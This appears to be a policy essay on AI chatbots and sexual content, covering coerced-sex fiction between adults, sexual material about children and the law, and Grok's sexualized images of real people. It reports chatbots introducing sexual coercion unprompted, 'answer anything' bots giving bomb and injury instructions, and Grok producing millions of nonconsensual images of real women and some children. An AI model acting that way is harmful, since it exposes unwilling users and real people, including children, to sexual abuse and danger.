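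The hardest part would be making the requests in each pair equally explicit. The researchers could ask people who don't know the study's purpose to rate how graphic each request is, and discard any pairs whose ratings differ. They would also need to test several interests, since a model might respond differently to boots and bondage, and include versions with and without the word "fetish", in case the word alone causes refusals. Graders should record softened replies and warnings as well as refusals.

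The sample would have to be much larger than Lai's. To distinguish a refusal rate of 10 percent from one of 20 percent by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 200 separate requests of each kind, or 800 for each model.

Searches of preprints, the web and the news found no chatbot study with this design, although one may exist. None of the searches was specifically for studies of image generators. Running 800 short requests costs little, so a developer could repeat the experiment on every new model before release.

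## Stories and role-play about coerced sex between adults

A person can meet Criterion B by acting on certain urges with a nonconsenting person. A fictional character is not a person, so a man who only writes fiction about his sadistic fantasies has not acted on them in this sense, however cruel the fiction is. Some AI developers still apply the word "nonconsensual" to fictional nonconsent, meaning stories and role-play that show invented adults in coerced sex, so the word is ambiguous unless the developer specifies whose consent is missing.

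### Whose consent is missing

In stories and role-play about coerced sex, "consent" could mean the consent of a character, the user, or a real person whom the story depicts. One can be missing while the others are present.

| Situation | Character | User | Real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist asks for a scene in which one invented adult rapes another | Does not consent | Wants the scene | None depicted |
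| A chatbot introduces a sexual assault into a user's detective story, unprompted | Does not consent | Has not agreed | None depicted |
| A user asks for a story in which a named colleague eagerly sleeps with him | Consents | Wants the story | Has not agreed |

A rule about characters' consent would block the novelist and allow the story about the colleague. That is hard to defend, because only the story about the colleague could humiliate a real person. In OpenAI's Model Spec, the ban on depicting nonconsensual sex is about the characters' consent, while "non-consensual intimate content" in its usage policies mainly concerns real people. Neither phrase clearly covers sexual scenes that the user didn't want.

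It can also be hard to tell whether a character consents. In some romance fiction, a character resists aloud while the narration makes clear that she is willing. Fan-fiction writers call stories "dubcon" when consent is dubious. Many private fantasies are similarly ambiguous.

### How common the fantasy is

The psychologists Critelli and Bivona (2008), in *Women's Erotic Rape Fantasies*, reviewed earlier research and found that between 31 and 57 percent of women had fantasies of being forced into sex, and that for 9 to 17 percent these were a frequent or favourite fantasy. Critelli and Bivona then surveyed students for *The nature of women's rape fantasies* (2009). Joyal and Cossette (2015), in *What Exactly Is an Unusual Sexual Fantasy?*, give figures for both men and women from the Quebec survey that Joyal used to criticize the concept of paraphilia. The social psychologist Lehmiller (2020),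 in *Fantasies About Being ‘Forced’ To Have Sex Are Common*, summarizes results from his American survey.

| People surveyed | What counted | Share with the fantasy |
|---|---|---|
| 355 female American students | A fantasy on a checklist that reflected the legal definition of rape | 62% |
| 1,516 adults in Quebec | At least a weak interest in being forced to have sex | 28.9% of women, 30.7% of men |
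| More than 4,000 Americans | Ever having fantasized about being forced to have sex | 61% of women, 54% of men, 68% of non-binary people |

Different definitions probably explain part of the spread. A legal definition of rape usually includes sex with someone too drunk to agree, which a woman might not describe as "forced". The results also depend on how strong an interest must be to count. In Quebec, 64.6 percent of women and 53.3 percent of men had at least a weak interest in being dominated. *Relationship Between Atypical Sexual Fantasies, Behavior, and Pornography Consumption* (2022) counted only moderate or strong fantasies and found them in 48.7 percent of women and 19.2 percent of men, though in a different sample.

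People who volunteer for sex surveys tend to be more open about sex than other people, so these figures may all be too high. But even if the true rate were half the lowest figure, about one woman in seven would have the fantasy. In the Quebec survey it was neither rare nor unusual by Joyal's cutoffs, so a developer could not justify refusing such stories by saying that hardly anyone wants them.

Fewer people imagine forcing someone else. In Quebec, 22.0 percent of men and 10.8 percent of women had fantasized about it, and almost the same shares had fantasized about abusing someone who was drunk, asleep or unconscious. Someone who asks for a story about coercion could therefore identify with either character, or could be a writer who has neither fantasy.

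### Fantasizing about force and wanting it to happen

The surveys give little reason to think that people who fantasize about being forced want to be raped. Lehmiller reports that his respondents tended to make their willingness clear, with remarks such as "I secretly want it". The person having the fantasy controls what happens and can stop it, which a rape victim can't. About half of the Quebec women who wrote down a submissive fantasy added that they would not want it to come true. That result rests on only about 30 women, and nobody had asked them about this, so the others may not have wanted it to come true either.

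Among the students who had these fantasies, 9 percent found them entirely aversive, 45 percent entirely erotic, and 46 percent a mixture of the two. The median frequency was about four times a year. Most of these women would presumably not meet Criterion A.

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for these fantasies. One is that women imagine being forced so that they don't have to feel guilty about wanting sex. Bivona, Critelli and Clark, in *Women's Rape Fantasies* (2012), tested this explanation and found no support for it. They found the most support for the idea that the fantasies are part of a general openness to sexual experience. In Quebec, people who fantasized about being dominated also tended to have more and stronger sexual fantasies of other kinds.

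Researchers disagree about whether past abuse contributes to fantasies of coerced sex. Lehmiller found that people with a history of sexual victimization were slightly more likely to have them, and suspects some use them to take control of an experience in which they had none. Joyal and Cossette cite Strassberg and Lockerd's 1998 study of 137 female students, which found no such link. A developer should not assume that a user who asks for such a story is a victim in need of help, though a few will be.

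### Character.AI: violent characters and unwanted scenes

Character.AI users write descriptions of characters, and a language model plays those characters in conversation. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), Kieserman, Mai and colleagues collected 5.76 million descriptions between April and August 2025. They analysed 2,468 of them in detail, including 1,468 of the most popular and a random sample of 1,000. They also analysed 2,078 posts from Reddit forums where users discuss the service.

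| What the description set up | Popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |

The character usually had more power than the user, as a boss, a prince or a crime lord, and was more often the violent one. This fits the surveys, in which more people imagined being forced than forcing someone. But the researchers did not count coerced sex separately, and their category for violence includes characters such as gangsters who are never violent toward the user. They also studied the characters' descriptions rather than conversations, so the figures show what the creators had in mind, not how often the model wrote coercive scenes.

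In the Reddit posts, some users complained that characters turned ordinary role-play sexual, including scenes between parents and children that the users had meant to be wholesome. One user who found descriptions of sexual assault triggering posted a screenshot of a character describing sexual coercion and warned others who might react the same way. Complaints that the characters were not sexual enough were far more common, especially after Character.AI tightened its filters. Reddit posters may not be typical users, and the researchers did not try to measure how often either problem occurred.

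### FlowGPT: sexual replies to users who had not used sexual language

In *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied actual conversations from FlowGPT, a site where users share customized chatbots. In May 2024, they collected 376 popular chatbots tagged "NSFW" ("not safe for work", a common warning for sexual or violent material). They also collected 307 conversations that users had made public. Two automated tools, one based on ChatGPT and one from Google, then checked the users' messages and the chatbots' replies separately.

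| Content found | ChatGPT-based tool | Google's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content in the user's messages | 47.2% | 39.4% |
| Sexual content in the chatbot's replies | 64.2% | 44.3% |
| Sexual content in the chatbot's replies only | 22.8% | 16.6% |
| Violent content in the user's messages | 20.5% | 14.3% |
| Violent content in the chatbot's replies | 18.9% | 4.9% |

The figures on violent replies are not reliable. The two tools' figures differ by a factor of nearly four, and the ChatGPT-based tool's ratings matched human judgments only slightly more often than chance would predict. Its ratings of sexual replies matched much better. The researchers did not count coercion separately, although they mention users who wrote scenes of sexual violence and chatbots that played slaves.

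In roughly one conversation in five, only the chatbot was sexual. Some of these users may have been willing, since they had chosen a chatbot with a warning tag for sexual material, and someone who types only "go on" may want what follows. But users could tell little from the tag about what to expect. When the researchers asked the chatbots that played characters what they could do together, 38.4 percent proposed ordinary activities such as watching a film, and 24.7 percent proposed explicit sex. Choosing one of these chatbots therefore did not amount to agreeing to a scene of coercion.

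### Asking the user

A rule about refusals can't prevent unwanted scenes that the model introduces itself, because there is no request to refuse. The model needs a separate rule not to introduce sexual coercion into a story unless the user has asked for it. This rule restricts users very little, since anyone who wants such a scene can ask for one.

Role-play makes consent harder to follow because the user speaks both as a character and as themselves. If a user playing a captive types "stop", the captive may be pleading with her captor, or the user may have had enough. People who practise bondage often agree on a safeword that always means a real request to stop. A chatbot could do the same, or step out of the story and ask. If it can't tell which the user means, it should pause, since an unnecessary interruption is a much smaller mistake than continuing an assault scene against the user's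 wishes.

Kieserman and colleagues suggest that Character.AI let users hide characters meant for intimacy, or add content tags like those on Archive of Our Own, a large fan-fiction site. They caution that users may overlook warnings and that researchers know little about how well warnings work. Tags also suit a finished story better than a conversation, because nobody knows at the start of a conversation what the model will write.

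### Does violent sexual material make people more aggressive?

Critics fear that fictional nonconsent may lead some users to hurt other people, by letting them rehearse an assault or by making coercion seem normal. The user's consent does not resolve this concern. Most of the relevant research concerns pornography, and researchers have argued about it for decades.

*A Meta-Analysis Summarizing the Effects of Pornography II* (Allen, D'Alessio and Brezgel, 1995) combined the results of laboratory experiments. Pictures of nudity reduced aggression afterwards, nonviolent sexual material increased it, and violent sexual material increased it more. Experiments can show cause and effect because the researchers decide who sees what. But these typically measured aggression by letting participants give what they believed were electric shocks to someone who had provoked them. The experimenter offered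 this option, nobody was punished for choosing it, and it bears little resemblance to rape.

*A Meta-Analysis of Pornography Consumption and Actual Acts of Sexual Aggression in General Population Studies* (Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus, 2016) combined 22 studies from seven countries and found that people who used more pornography were more likely to have been sexually aggressive. The results suggested that violent content may strengthen the link. These studies can't easily rule out that aggressive people seek out violent pornography, although the link also appeared in studies that followed people over time.

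Ferguson and Hartley (2022) are the main critics. In *Pornography and Sexual Aggression*, they found no convincing link between nonviolent pornography and sexual aggression and a weak correlation for violent pornography, and concluded that the evidence could not show which way the influence runs. Better-designed studies tended to find weaker links. Ferguson and Hartley also found that sexual aggression tended to fall where pornography became more available. That makes a large harmful effect less likely, but many other things in a society change over the same period, and the comparison is weak evidence about violent pornography in particular.

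Neil Malamuth, a psychologist who has studied the question since the 1970s, takes a position in between. He argues that violent pornography adds to the risk mainly among men who are already prone to sexual aggression for other reasons, such as hostility toward women. This would explain why the average effect looks small, and it is probably the most serious reason for caution. A chatbot usually can't identify these users, but if one mentions a real person he is angry with or an assault he is considering, the model should stop writing the story.

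None of these analyses tested stories that a user writes with a chatbot, so the size of the effect of such stories is unknown. The effect could be stronger than a film's because the user takes part, decides what happens and can repeat the scene, or weaker because there are no real bodies to look at.

### Fantasies and attitudes

Research on fantasies bears more directly on the idea of rehearsal. The International Society for Sexual Medicine's *The Link Between Aggressive Sexual Fantasy Frequency and Sexual Aggression* summarizes a 2023 paper by Bondü based on four samples. People who more often fantasized about hurting others for sexual arousal were more likely to report having been sexually aggressive. The frequency of these fantasies predicted aggression better than their vividness or whether the imagined partner consented.

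Bondü measured fantasies and behaviour at the same time, so the results can't show that fantasizing leads to aggression. They also don't show that reading a story makes the fantasies more frequent. Even if the results supported refusing fiction, they wouldn't support a rule based on whether the character consents, since imagined consent added little to the prediction. A developer worried that stories let readers rehearse aggression would have almost as much reason to refuse those in which one character willingly lets another hurt her. ICD-11 does treat consensual and coercive sadism very differently, but it does so because of what happens to real partners.

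*Power, desire, and pleasure in sexual fantasies* (Zurbriggen and Yost, 2004) found that men who fantasized about dominance were more likely to accept rape myths, which are false beliefs such as that victims usually provoke the attack. Fantasies of submission were not linked to problematic attitudes in either sex. Women who had more emotional and romantic fantasies were also more likely to accept rape myths. Few people would treat that correlation as a reason for chatbots to refuse to write love stories, and the correlation among men is no better a reason to refuse stories about dominance.

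People who worry about normalization can also point to changes in sexual habits. *Prevalence and Demographic Correlates of “Rough Sex” Behaviors* cites a 2022 German survey of 1,101 adults, 29 percent of whom said they had ever had rough sex. Adults under 40 were more likely to report it than older adults, even though older adults had had more years to try it. That suggests a change between generations, unless older people were less willing to admit it. But rough sex can be consensual, and the survey does not show that pornography or fiction caused any change.

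The concern about normalization applies to some stories more than others. A story in which the victim ends up enjoying the rape repeats a rape myth, while a novel that follows a victim through her attacker's trial does not make rape seem acceptable. Anthropic's ban on content that "glorifies" sexual violence seems intended to distinguish between the two. But many of the fantasies in the surveys resemble the first story, because the person having them enjoys the imagined scene. A developer who allows only serious treatments will turn away most people who have this common fantasy, because of a link between fiction and attitudes that researchers have not established.

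### Survivors as readers and writers

Some survivors of sexual assault find descriptions of it deeply distressing, as the Character.AI user with the screenshot did. This is a strong reason not to show such scenes to people who haven't asked for them, but a weak reason to refuse someone who has, because nobody else sees a private conversation with a chatbot. The reason becomes stronger if the user can publish the conversation, as on FlowGPT, but a warning or filter can deal with most of that problem.

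Survivors also write about assault. Roxane Gay, who has described being raped as a girl, wrote *An Untamed State* (2014), a novel about a woman whose kidnappers rape her repeatedly. A writer working on such a book might want a chatbot to draft or criticize a scene. In a post, one Character.AI user described using role-play to revisit situations that had set off mental health episodes, and valued it as a controlled setting where nobody could get hurt. The post does not mention sexual assault, and one person's account can't show that the method is safe or effective. But a chatbot that refused such requests to protect survivors would also turn away survivors who want help writing about what happened to them.

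*Treading Lightly* (Centre for Free Expression, 2025), a Canadian article about how publishers handle rape fantasies, suggests that some publishers avoid the word "rape" because of legal risk. England and Canada restrict some sexually violent material. A developer may therefore have to refuse some content in certain countries even if it does not think the content is harmful. It should then treat the refusal as a legal restriction and not present it to users as a judgment about their fantasies.

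On balance, the evidence does not justify refusing every story about coerced sex between fictional adults. A developer can still reasonably exclude graphic scenes from a homework helper or a product for teenagers, as it would graphic scenes of consensual sex. In a product for adults, the better rule is for the AI to write such fiction only when the user asks for it, and to stop if the user seems to have a real victim in mind.

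### Fiction and practical help

Someone who asks which sedative would go unnoticed in a drink, or how to get a reluctant date alone, is asking for help with an assault. An AI system should refuse, because the answer could be used to injure a real person who has not consented. The user's sexual interests don't change this, and neither does psychiatrists' long dispute over whether arousal to coercion is a disorder.

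Harmful instructions can still be used when they appear in a story. A thriller can show a man slipping something into a glass, and the reader will understand the danger without learning the name of the drug or the dose. A developer can ask whether a passage would still work as instructions without the characters' names. If it would, the model should leave out the details that make it usable, and it can usually still write the scene.

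Users had built some of the chatbots that Li and colleagues studied to answer anything. Besides erotic stories, these chatbots produced practical instructions for making a bomb and, in one conversation, for physically hurting someone. If mainstream systems refuse to write uncensored fiction, people who want it may end up using chatbots like these. Kieserman and colleagues similarly warn that heavy restrictions on Character.AI may send users to less regulated platforms.

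A model should also avoid refusing people who are trying to prevent an assault or recover from one. A woman who asks how to tell whether someone has drugged her drink, or how long a hospital can detect the drug, needs a prompt answer. A rapist may ask in the same words, but an answer about symptoms, testing and emergency care gives him little help, while a refusal could delay her until a test no longer works.

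## Sexual content about children

Under the DSM, a man who is attracted to children has no disorder if he has never acted on the attraction and is not troubled by it. OpenAI and Anthropic still refuse to provide him with sexual material about children, as they refuse everyone else. It would be absurd for a developer to use the DSM's criteria to decide whom to refuse, because its chatbot would then write the material for a man who was content with his attraction and refuse one who was distressed by it.

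AI systems should refuse to make sexual images of children whatever the user's diagnosis, because a diagnosis doesn't change what an image shows or where it may end up. Some people who want these images may have no sexual interest in children. TechBriefly's *OpenAI releases Child Safety Blueprint to fight AI-enabled abuse* (2026) reports that criminals use AI to make fake explicit images of children for financial sextortion, in which they threaten to publish the images unless the victim pays. No test of sexual interest in children would identify a blackmailer who only wants money, or the many child molesters who have no pedophilic pattern of arousal.

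Companies that disagree about erotica for adults agree that AI systems should refuse to produce sexual content about children. In April 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a joint commitment to child-safety measures with companies that included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Stability AI. But the reasons for refusing don't apply equally to photorealistic images, drawings and text.

### Real children behind generated material

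Photographs of child abuse are illegal mainly because someone had to abuse a child to make them. A generated picture can involve real children in other ways, even if no child was abused to make it.

One is through the pictures a model learned from. PACT, an American child-protection group, argues in its statement *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* that such material "is not created in a vacuum" because image generators depend on existing images. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images through links in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. His finding supports PACT's argument for some models, but the argument is weaker for a model whose developer kept abuse images out of the training data, although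 the children in the remaining photographs never agreed to this use either.

The harm is much clearer when the content depicts a particular child. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child abuse images online and has them removed. According to its *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*, hundreds of British under-18s who reported sexual images of themselves said the images were faked or manipulated. Such a picture can humiliate a child nobody has touched, and a blackmailer can use it as easily as a real one. Drawings and stories can also do harm, because classmates may recognize the child in a drawing, and a story can name the child.

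### Investigators' time and grooming

Photorealistic images also make it harder to find children who are being abused. An investigator who can't tell whether a picture is real may spend days searching for a child who does not exist. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* reports that the charity found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Better searching could explain some of that rise, but the extra images still have to be checked. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (2026) says that police and nonprofits have reported growing difficulty keeping up with the volume.

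OpenAI responded in November 2026 with a classifier that detects suspected CSAM and indicates whether AI may have made it. Vetted organizations can use it for free. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new tool would flag 48 percent fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tools while finding about as many abusive ones. If the existing tools flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them were abusive, the new one would flag about 520 and still find roughly 100. Reviewers would still have to look at those 520 images, so a good classifier reduces their burden, but AI systems still have a reason to refuse requests for this material.

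Drawings are rarely mistaken for photographs of a crime, and stories can't be, but reviewers still spend time on both when someone reports them.

Grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust to abuse them, is a reason to refuse all three kinds of material. An offender can show a child sexual pictures to make abuse seem normal, and a cartoon may serve that purpose as well as a photograph. An offender can also use text to groom a child directly, and TechBriefly reports that criminals are using AI to write convincing grooming messages. Such a message may contain nothing sexual, so a developer that looks only for explicit content will miss it.

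The table shows how far each reason applies, including the possibility that the material makes users more likely to abuse a child.

| Reason to refuse | Photorealistic images | Drawings | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real children in the source images | Yes, if the model learned from abuse images or the user supplied a photograph | The same, if an image generator made the drawing | No |
| Likeness of a real child | If people can recognize the child | If people can recognize the child | If the child is named or identifiable |
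| Burden on investigators | Heavy | Light | Light |
| Use in grooming | Yes | Yes | Yes, including messages that are not explicit |
| Possible escalation to abuse | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven |

The case for refusing is overwhelming for photorealistic images and for anything about an identifiable child. It is weakest for a written story about an invented child, where it depends on the risks that the story could be used to groom a child, that it could lead the user towards abuse, and that the character may be a real child the user knows, such as a niece, with the name changed.

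A model can refuse to sexualize children and still discuss abuse. It can discuss *Lolita*, explain the signs of grooming to a parent, or help a survivor write a memoir. A novelist can convey that a character was abused, and how it affected her, without describing the child sexually.

### What American law prohibits

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that only appeared to show a minor. The government had argued that pedophiles could use virtual images to seduce children, that the images would stimulate their desires, and that prosecutors would struggle to prove that a picture showed a real child. These are close to the arguments about grooming, escalation and investigators' time, and the justices rejected all three as grounds for the ban. On grooming, they pointed out that cartoons, video games and candy can also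 be used to lure children, yet nobody would expect a ban on those. The comparison is a little glib, since sexual images of children have far fewer innocent uses than candy. The ruling did not affect a separate ban on altering pictures of real children, which nobody had challenged.

Congress responded in 2003 with a law based on obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. The law, section 1466A of the federal criminal code, covers visual depictions of any kind, including drawings and cartoons, and the minor depicted does not have to exist. But for the charges relevant here, the picture must be obscene. A jury must find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, shameful or morbid) interest in sex by community standards, that it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and that it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

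The most important recent case under this law concerns Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer. Prosecutors allege that he used Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make photorealistic sexual images of young children, and that he sent some to a minor on Instagram. They concede that the charged images do not depict an actual child. He was charged with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to a minor. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

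The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *United States v. Anderegg* on 25 August 2026, relying on three Supreme Court rulings. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) gave people a right to possess obscene material at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed an exception for sexual images of actual children. *Free Speech Coalition* then rejected the government's main arguments for treating images of virtual children the same way. The Seventh Circuit therefore concluded that the exception did not cover images like Anderegg's and that he had a right to keep them at home.

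The judges were uneasy about this result, noting that the Supreme Court had ruled on virtual images nearly 25 years earlier, when today's image generators were probably unimaginable. But they said that only the Supreme Court could change the rule. PACT reports that two of the three judges joined a separate opinion asking the Supreme Court to update its guidance. Calvert (2026) also argues that the Court needs to clarify the law, in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, a commentary published in November by a conservative think tank.

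The ruling is narrower than some headlines implied. It left in place the charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor. It also concerns a man who ran the software himself, so it would not obviously protect a company whose servers make such an image and send it to a customer. A user's right to keep something at home also doesn't oblige anyone to make it for him, because the First Amendment limits the government, not private companies such as OpenAI.

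The legal status of drawings remains disputed. In March, Hall and Carpenter's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the 2003 law can constitutionally apply to a drawing of nobody real. It was filed for a man convicted over a hand-drawn cartoon on his computer. The right to private possession did not settle his case because he was convicted of possession with intent to distribute.

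The 2003 law doesn't cover written stories. Older obscenity laws can, but prosecutions over such stories are rare. In 2008 Karen Fletcher, an American who ran a subscription website of stories about the sexual abuse of children, pleaded guilty to federal obscenity charges.

### Britain's broader offences

Under British law, it matters much less whether the child exists or where the picture is kept. Since the 1990s, the ban on indecent photographs of children in England and Wales has covered "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs. A 2009 law made it a crime to possess certain pornographic drawings and cartoons of children, even at home. Someone in England could therefore be convicted for keeping the kind of images that Anderegg had a right to keep in Wisconsin.

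Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, set out an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model optimized to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It also proposed extending a ban on "paedophile manuals", which contain advice on abusing children, to cover advice on using AI to do so. Ministers later added a plan to let authorized testers check whether models can produce child abuse images, because a developer that made one as a test could be committing a crime.

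A developer that refuses all three kinds of material doesn't need to know which country a user is in. It also has reasons to refuse that don't depend on the law. Even if the Supreme Court extended Anderegg's right to every fictional image, the pictures would still be useful for grooming and would still confuse investigators.

### Substitution or escalation

Some people argue that fictional material could prevent abuse, because a man who is attracted to children might use generated pictures or stories instead of photographs of real abuse, or instead of approaching a child. The Supreme Court made a related point about the market in *Free Speech Coalition*, reasoning that few pornographers would risk prosecution by abusing real children if virtual images were identical to illegal ones. Others argue that the material strengthens the attraction, makes abuse seem acceptable, and leaves some users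 wanting something more extreme.

The best-known evidence for substitution comes from national crime figures. In *Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic* (2011), Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss found that reported child sexual abuse fell after the country legalized pornography at the end of communist rule, and they noted similar declines in Denmark and Japan. Possessing child pornography was also legal in the Czech Republic for many years. But much else in Czech society changed at the same time, and the study couldn't show whether the people who used the material were the ones who abused fewer children. Even if the material did reduce abuse, other children had been harmed to make much of it.

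Supporters of the escalation view can cite an anonymous survey of people searching for abuse material on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. Insoll, Ovaska, Nurmi and colleagues (2022) reported that 42 percent of 1,546 respondents said they had sought direct contact with children online after viewing such material. However, some of these respondents may have sought contact anyway, and the survey had no comparison group of similar people who had not seen the material.

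A review by Seto, Hanson and Babchishin (2011) examined men caught for online sexual offences, mostly involving child pornography. About 12 percent had an officially recorded contact offence, meaning one committed against a victim in person. In the six studies that also used the men's own accounts, 55 percent admitted one. Over follow-up periods of between one and a half and six years, 2.0 percent were caught committing a new contact offence. The first two figures show that many of these men had already abused someone, while the third suggests that most do not abuse anyone soon after being caught. Undetected offences would make the third figure too low, and none of the three measures the effect of the material itself.

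These studies mainly concern photographs and videos of real children, and none tested AI-generated pictures or stories about fictional children. Researchers can hardly give sexual material about children to one randomly chosen group and count later offences. So nobody knows whether fictional material prevents abuse, encourages it or does neither, and the answer may differ from person to person.

A developer should not tell users that a story will turn them into abusers, because the evidence doesn't show that. But the idea that such stories could substitute for abuse is too speculative to justify supplying them. The developer of a public chatbot cannot follow what happens to its users, so it would not find out if the material had made one of them more dangerous. If clinicians ever test the idea, they should do it with patients they know and can monitor.

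The research on stories about coerced sex between adults is also inconclusive, but a developer can reasonably allow them. Sexual stories about children differ partly because refusing them affects fewer people, since fantasies about sex with children are rare and fantasies of coercion between adults are common. They also put children at risk, because an offender can use such a story to groom a child, and children are poorly placed to protect themselves. Treating the two kinds of story differently is a judgment about which mistake would be worse, and someone who puts more weight on freedom to write fiction could reasonably dispute it for stories about wholly invented children.

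### The warning on Pornhub

When a system refuses to produce the material, there is still the question of what else it should do for the person who asked. The best evidence on this comes from reThink, a warning and chatbot that went live on the British version of Pornhub in March 2022. The IWF developed it with another British charity, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation.

Pornhub's owner, Aylo, keeps a list of more than 28,000 banned search terms in many languages. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink chatbot evaluation*, people who searched for one of them saw a pop-up chatbot and a warning that the behaviour was illegal. The chatbot directed them to Stop It Now, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's website and confidential helpline for people worried about their own sexual thoughts or behaviour towards children.

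*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) examined the results up to August 2023 and found that searches for abuse material on the site had fallen. The chatbot had appeared 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for more information, 490 visits to the Stop It Now website and about 68 calls or chats with the helpline.

That is about one request for information for every 1,700 appearances. The rate is very low, but one person could trigger the chatbot many times, and some people may have remembered the service and contacted it later. Showing the message again also costs almost nothing. If even a few of the 68 people who contacted the helpline would otherwise have abused a child, the project was well worth running.

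The evidence that the warning stopped people from searching is more encouraging but harder to interpret. Scanlan's slide presentation *reThink Chatbot* reports that most sessions included only one such search and that most users stopped after a warning. Some would have stopped anyway, particularly if their search returned nothing. The fall in total searches is better evidence, but people who gave up on Pornhub may have gone to another site, which Aylo's records would not show. The evaluation therefore gives good reason to show a warning and offer help, but it does not establish that fewer people looked at abuse images overall.

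### What OpenAI now does in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced a similar approach on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. When someone tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT interrupts with a warning that explains the consequences and points them toward help. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also removes the conversation and suspends the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available during that time. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, account closure or a report to the authorities. OpenAI's advisers included the Lucy Faithfull Foundation and Joel Scanlan, who led the evaluation of reThink.

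Keeping support available is the best part of this design. Someone who has just been warned may be more willing than usual to talk to a counsellor, and a complete lockout would end the conversation. Reporting is harder to get right. Some requests reveal a child in danger, and the possibility of a report may deter people from asking for material, but it may also frighten people who only want help. OpenAI can reduce that fear by stating, if it is true, that it acts on attempts to obtain material or harm a child and does not report anyone merely for describing an attraction.

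A banned search term on Pornhub leaves little doubt about what the person wants, but the same words typed into ChatGPT could come from a survivor describing her childhood or a teenager whose ex-boyfriend is threatening to publish a picture. Suspending either of them for a day would be a serious mistake. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, on how AI systems should respond when users disclose child sexual exploitation or abuse.

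### When someone asks for help

The DSM's distinction between an attraction and what a person does about it is useful here. A man who tells a chatbot that he is attracted to children, has never touched one and wants to keep it that way has not asked for anything harmful. The attraction by itself isn't a crime in the United States or Britain. If the chatbot refuses him as it would someone who wants abuse images, it turns away a person who is trying not to hurt anyone.

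Such people have good reason to keep their attraction secret. Michael First warns that in a custody dispute, the label of pedophilia alone is likely to harm a parent as much as a diagnosis of pedophilic disorder. Someone might first mention the attraction to a chatbot because it seems private, and a hostile answer may convince them that it's not safe to tell a therapist either.

The chatbot should answer calmly, without treating him as an offender or suggesting that sex with a child could ever be acceptable. It can explain that some therapists work with people who have these attractions, and give him the details of a confidential service such as Stop It Now. If he says that he is alone with a child and afraid of what he might do, the chatbot should immediately tell him to leave the child with a safe adult and call a helpline or the emergency services. It should respond this way whether or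 not he meets Criterion B, because a man who isn't distressed may still want advice on avoiding risky situations.

There is some evidence that treatment helps even people who are already offending. Lätth, Landgren and colleagues (2022) recruited 160 users of child abuse material, mainly through dark-web forums, and randomly assigned them to eight weeks of online cognitive behavioural therapy or a placebo treatment. The therapy group reported a larger reduction in time spent viewing the material. The results relied on self-reports, and a reduction does not mean that participants stopped, but this evidence is stronger than any for substitution.

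A user may also ask for help and for sexual material about children in the same conversation. For example, he may say, and sincerely believe, that a sexual story about a child would keep him away from real children. The chatbot should decline to write the story, tell him that nobody knows whether such stories help, and keep talking with him about what might help.

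## Sexual images of real people made with Grok

In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce a huge number of sexualized pictures of real people. Most of the pictures showed women, many of whom had not consented. Most showed adults, but some showed children. What the users wanted to see was mostly ordinary, so a rule against unusual sexual interests would have stopped very little of this.

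### From the "spicy" mode to the January restrictions

Grok has its own account on X. Anyone can ask it for a picture by mentioning it in a post, and Grok replies publicly with the image. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind nonconsensual images, cites a news report from May 2025 that Grok was already removing women's clothes in images on request. In August 2025 xAI added a "Spicy Mode", which TechSpot describes as designed for sexual and other adult material. Such a mode need not wrong anyone if the adults it shows are invented. The problem arose when X made it easy for users to start from a photograph of a real person.

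X introduced that feature on 29 December, according to an Independent article carried by Newswav. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

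On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". DW reports that the restriction applied to paying users too. X also said it would stop users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal.

Conger and colleagues found that after these changes, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still made sexual images in private. X's rule restricted clothing, but the complaint was that women had not consented to the images, which applies to leotards as much as to bikinis.

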